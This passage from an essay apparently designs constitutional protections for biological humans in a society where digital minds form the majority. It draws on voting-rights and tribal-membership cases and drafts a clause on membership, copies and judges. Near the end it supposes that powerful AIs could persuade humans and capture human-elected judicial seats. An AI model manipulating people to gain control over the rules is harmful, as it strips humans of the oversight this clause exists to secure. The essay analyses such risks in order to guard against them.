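Section 2 survives, but a state is now liable only if the evidence supports "a strong inference that the State intentionally drew its districts" to disadvantage minority voters because of their race (quoted in FindLaw). Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that this turns the results test back into a restatement of the constitutional ban on purposeful discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent that states could now "systematically dilute" minority voting power (quoted in NOTUS). According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling*, this was the third time in 13 years that the Court had narrowed the Act. The first, in 2013, effectively ended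 the advance-approval requirement that Richmond had faced.

The *Callais* majority's position reflects a real difficulty. A test of racial effects pushes states to sort voters by race to pass it, and the constitution makes such sorting suspect. An effect test for humans would likewise require officials to count humans separately, and a court that forbade classification by humanity would not allow that. But *Callais* also shows how a court can remove most of a safeguard by reinterpreting it, while the legislature's words stay in force.

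Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling*, which strongly opposes the decision, also points out that a state can now defend a map by claiming it sought party advantage. If most members of a group vote for the same party, a map drawn to hurt the party may look the same as one drawn to hurt the group. A digital legislature could similarly claim it excluded people for opposing its land laws, not for being human.

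#### Combining purpose and effect

A clause that protects humans can't rely on either test alone. A purpose test misses the good-faith changes discussed earlier, and an effect test would block every honest admission to a shared fund.

A reviewer could instead use a change's effect to assign the burden of proof. If the change would reduce members' money, votes or protection, its supporters should have to show that they have a reason unrelated to those losses, and that no milder version would serve it. Suppose legislators want to admit a billion uploads because they believe that deleting an upload is killing. They can protect the uploads' lives immediately without changing the fund or the veto. If some supporters lose interest in the bill once it no longer affects money or votes, they have shown that they wanted the money or votes. Others may sincerely think that equality requires a share of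 the fund and a vote, but they would have to argue for that openly.

### When members control who belongs

Keeping the majority out of membership decisions usually leaves those decisions to the group's existing members, who can also abuse that power. Julia Martinez belonged to Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American nation in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but denied it to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the Pueblo's land but could not vote in its elections and had no right to stay after her death. When she could not persuade the Pueblo to change the rule, she and one of her daughters sued.

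A federal statute of 1968 requires tribes to give people equal protection, but in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) the Supreme Court held that Congress had allowed only people in detention to sue in federal court to enforce it. The Court therefore did not decide whether the Pueblo's membership rule was fair. Justice Marshall reasoned that a tribe's power to define its membership is central to its existence as an independent political community. The Finnish dispute over the Sámi roll gives some support to that concern. But the ruling meant that Martinez's children could turn only to the Pueblo that had excluded them to enforce their right to equality.

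The Cherokee Nation voted to expel people who were already members. Some Cherokees had held Black people in slavery. In an 1866 treaty with the United States, the Nation promised the freedmen and their descendants all the rights of native Cherokees. Around 1900 a federal commission drew up the Dawes Rolls, from which Cherokee citizens still trace their descent. The commission put the freedmen on a separate list, though some of them had Cherokee ancestors. From the 1980s the Nation required citizens to descend from someone on the list of Cherokees "by blood", which excluded most descendants of the freedmen.

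In 2006 the Nation's highest court ruled that its constitution made these descendants of freedmen citizens, and that a statute could not change this. The following year the voters amended the constitution. About 8,700 people voted, 77 per cent of them in favour, and about 2,800 descendants stood to lose their citizenship. Putting the definition in the constitution delayed the expulsion by only a year, because the amendment did not need the consent of the people it would expel.

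The Nation's highest court upheld the amendment in 2011, but the treaty finally protected the freedmen's descendants. In *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* (2017), a federal court held that the treaty entitled them to citizenship on the same terms as other Cherokees. The Nation accepted the decision, and in 2021 its supreme court removed the words "by blood" from its constitution. In July 2025, the highest court of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation reached a similar conclusion about that nation's own 1866 treaty.

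A founding roll for humans could also carry its compilers' prejudices into the future, as the Dawes Rolls did. The treaty worked because Cherokee voters could not repeal it, although American law allows Congress to override a treaty with a Native nation by ordinary statute.

Easy membership rules protect an orphan without papers or a heavily edited child, but they can also admit a digital mind with a plausible story. If members decide every case, they can keep out the digital mind, but also Julia Martinez's children. The earlier example of two opposed blocs shows that no single threshold of support can solve this once digital minds outnumber humans. A constitution could, however, separate the decisions by giving members full control over admitting strangers but none over whether their own children or fellow members belong.

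### A clause with separate rules for entry and removal

The following clause would replace paragraphs 4 and 5 of the original. The rules already proposed on evidence, lawsuits and voluntary exit would apply alongside it.

> a. The original members are all biological humans alive on the founding date and their descendants. A descendant is anyone born with a biological human body who has an original member as a genetic parent, or whom an original member carried in pregnancy. Membership does not require registration.
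> b. No law, vote, judgment or amendment may end or suspend a living member's membership.
> c. Anyone else may join only if a majority of the original members approve that kind of newcomer and a maximum number. Newcomers do not vote on admissions or on the humans' veto, and do not reduce what original members receive.
> d. A copy of a member is a newcomer, even if it is the same person. When an original member dies, one upload she has named may take her place.
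> e. The original members elect four judges and the legislature appoints four. No ruling may change anyone's status or reduce a member's protection unless three judges from each side agree. The judges must consider effect as well as purpose.
> f. This clause prevails over any guarantee of equality. Amending any part of it, including this paragraph, requires the approval of nine-tenths of all voters and two-thirds of the original members in two votes ten years apart.

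#### An implant threshold

If the legislature adopts the limit on brain implants described earlier, paragraph b protects everyone already in the class. Paragraph a protects people born later, because their membership depends on their birth and not on later surgery.

The legislature could then leave the definition of membership unchanged and narrow the meaning of "killing". It might let manufacturers switch off an implant after a missed payment and call this repossession. A court could accept this reading only if three of the judges whom the original members elected agreed, because it would reduce a member's protection.

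#### Newborns whom nobody registers

Officials might stop registering edited children. If 100 million are born each year and officials register none of them, the register will be missing 1.8 billion people after eighteen years. No election will have revealed the gap, because the oldest of them will only just be reaching voting age. Paragraph a still makes them all members, and a single lawsuit could establish this for the whole group.

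But an office that refuses to register children may also refuse to pay them. Humans could keep their own register, and the state would have to accept each entry until somebody proved it false. This would guard against narrowing the protected class but risk diluting it, since a corrupt registrar could add a million children who did not exist. Inspectors could limit the fraud by checking a random sample of entries, because a biological child has a physical home they can visit.

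#### Mass admission of copies

The legislature cannot simply admit a trillion copies, because paragraph c requires the original members' consent and a maximum number. A statute could instead declare that Ann's thousand copies are Ann, which would make them existing members, all protected by the rule against removal. Paragraph d prevents this by treating copies as newcomers, whether or not they really are Ann.

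Two slower routes to diluting the class remain. Uploads who inherit places could still hold half of the original members' votes after about 80 years, as calculated earlier. Preventing this would mean breaking the promise to people who expect to survive as uploads. A company could also take cells from one willing member, use artificial wombs to produce millions of biological children, and raise them to support the digital majority. These children would all qualify under paragraph a. A stricter birth rule would exclude them, but it would also exclude other children from artificial wombs.

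#### A new meaning for "human"

The meaning of "human" matters less in this clause, because most disputes would be about the founding date, descent or an existing membership. A court could still read "biological humans" to exclude people who were in comas on the founding date, or stretch "biological human body" to cover a laboratory-grown body that a digital mind controlled from elsewhere. Either reading would need the support of three judges from each side.

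The protection then depends on how the original members choose their judges. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest limiting people's exposure to such persuasion or using "guardian AIs" to protect them from it. If the digital majority could win three of the four human-elected seats, it would control the interpretation of every other paragraph. It could use the same influence in votes on admissions and amendments.

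The court might also be unable to agree. Suppose it has to decide the status of a child found without papers and of an adult body that may be under a digital mind's control. A rule that excludes anyone the judges disagree about could leave the child with no protection, while a rule that admits anyone with a living human body would let a company grow bodies by the million to gain votes. A tie could instead mean that both are covered by the ban on killing but get no vote or share of the fund until better evidence emerges. This would protect the child's life and keep the company from gaining votes, but a child who never found the evidence would grow up without a vote on the laws that protect her.
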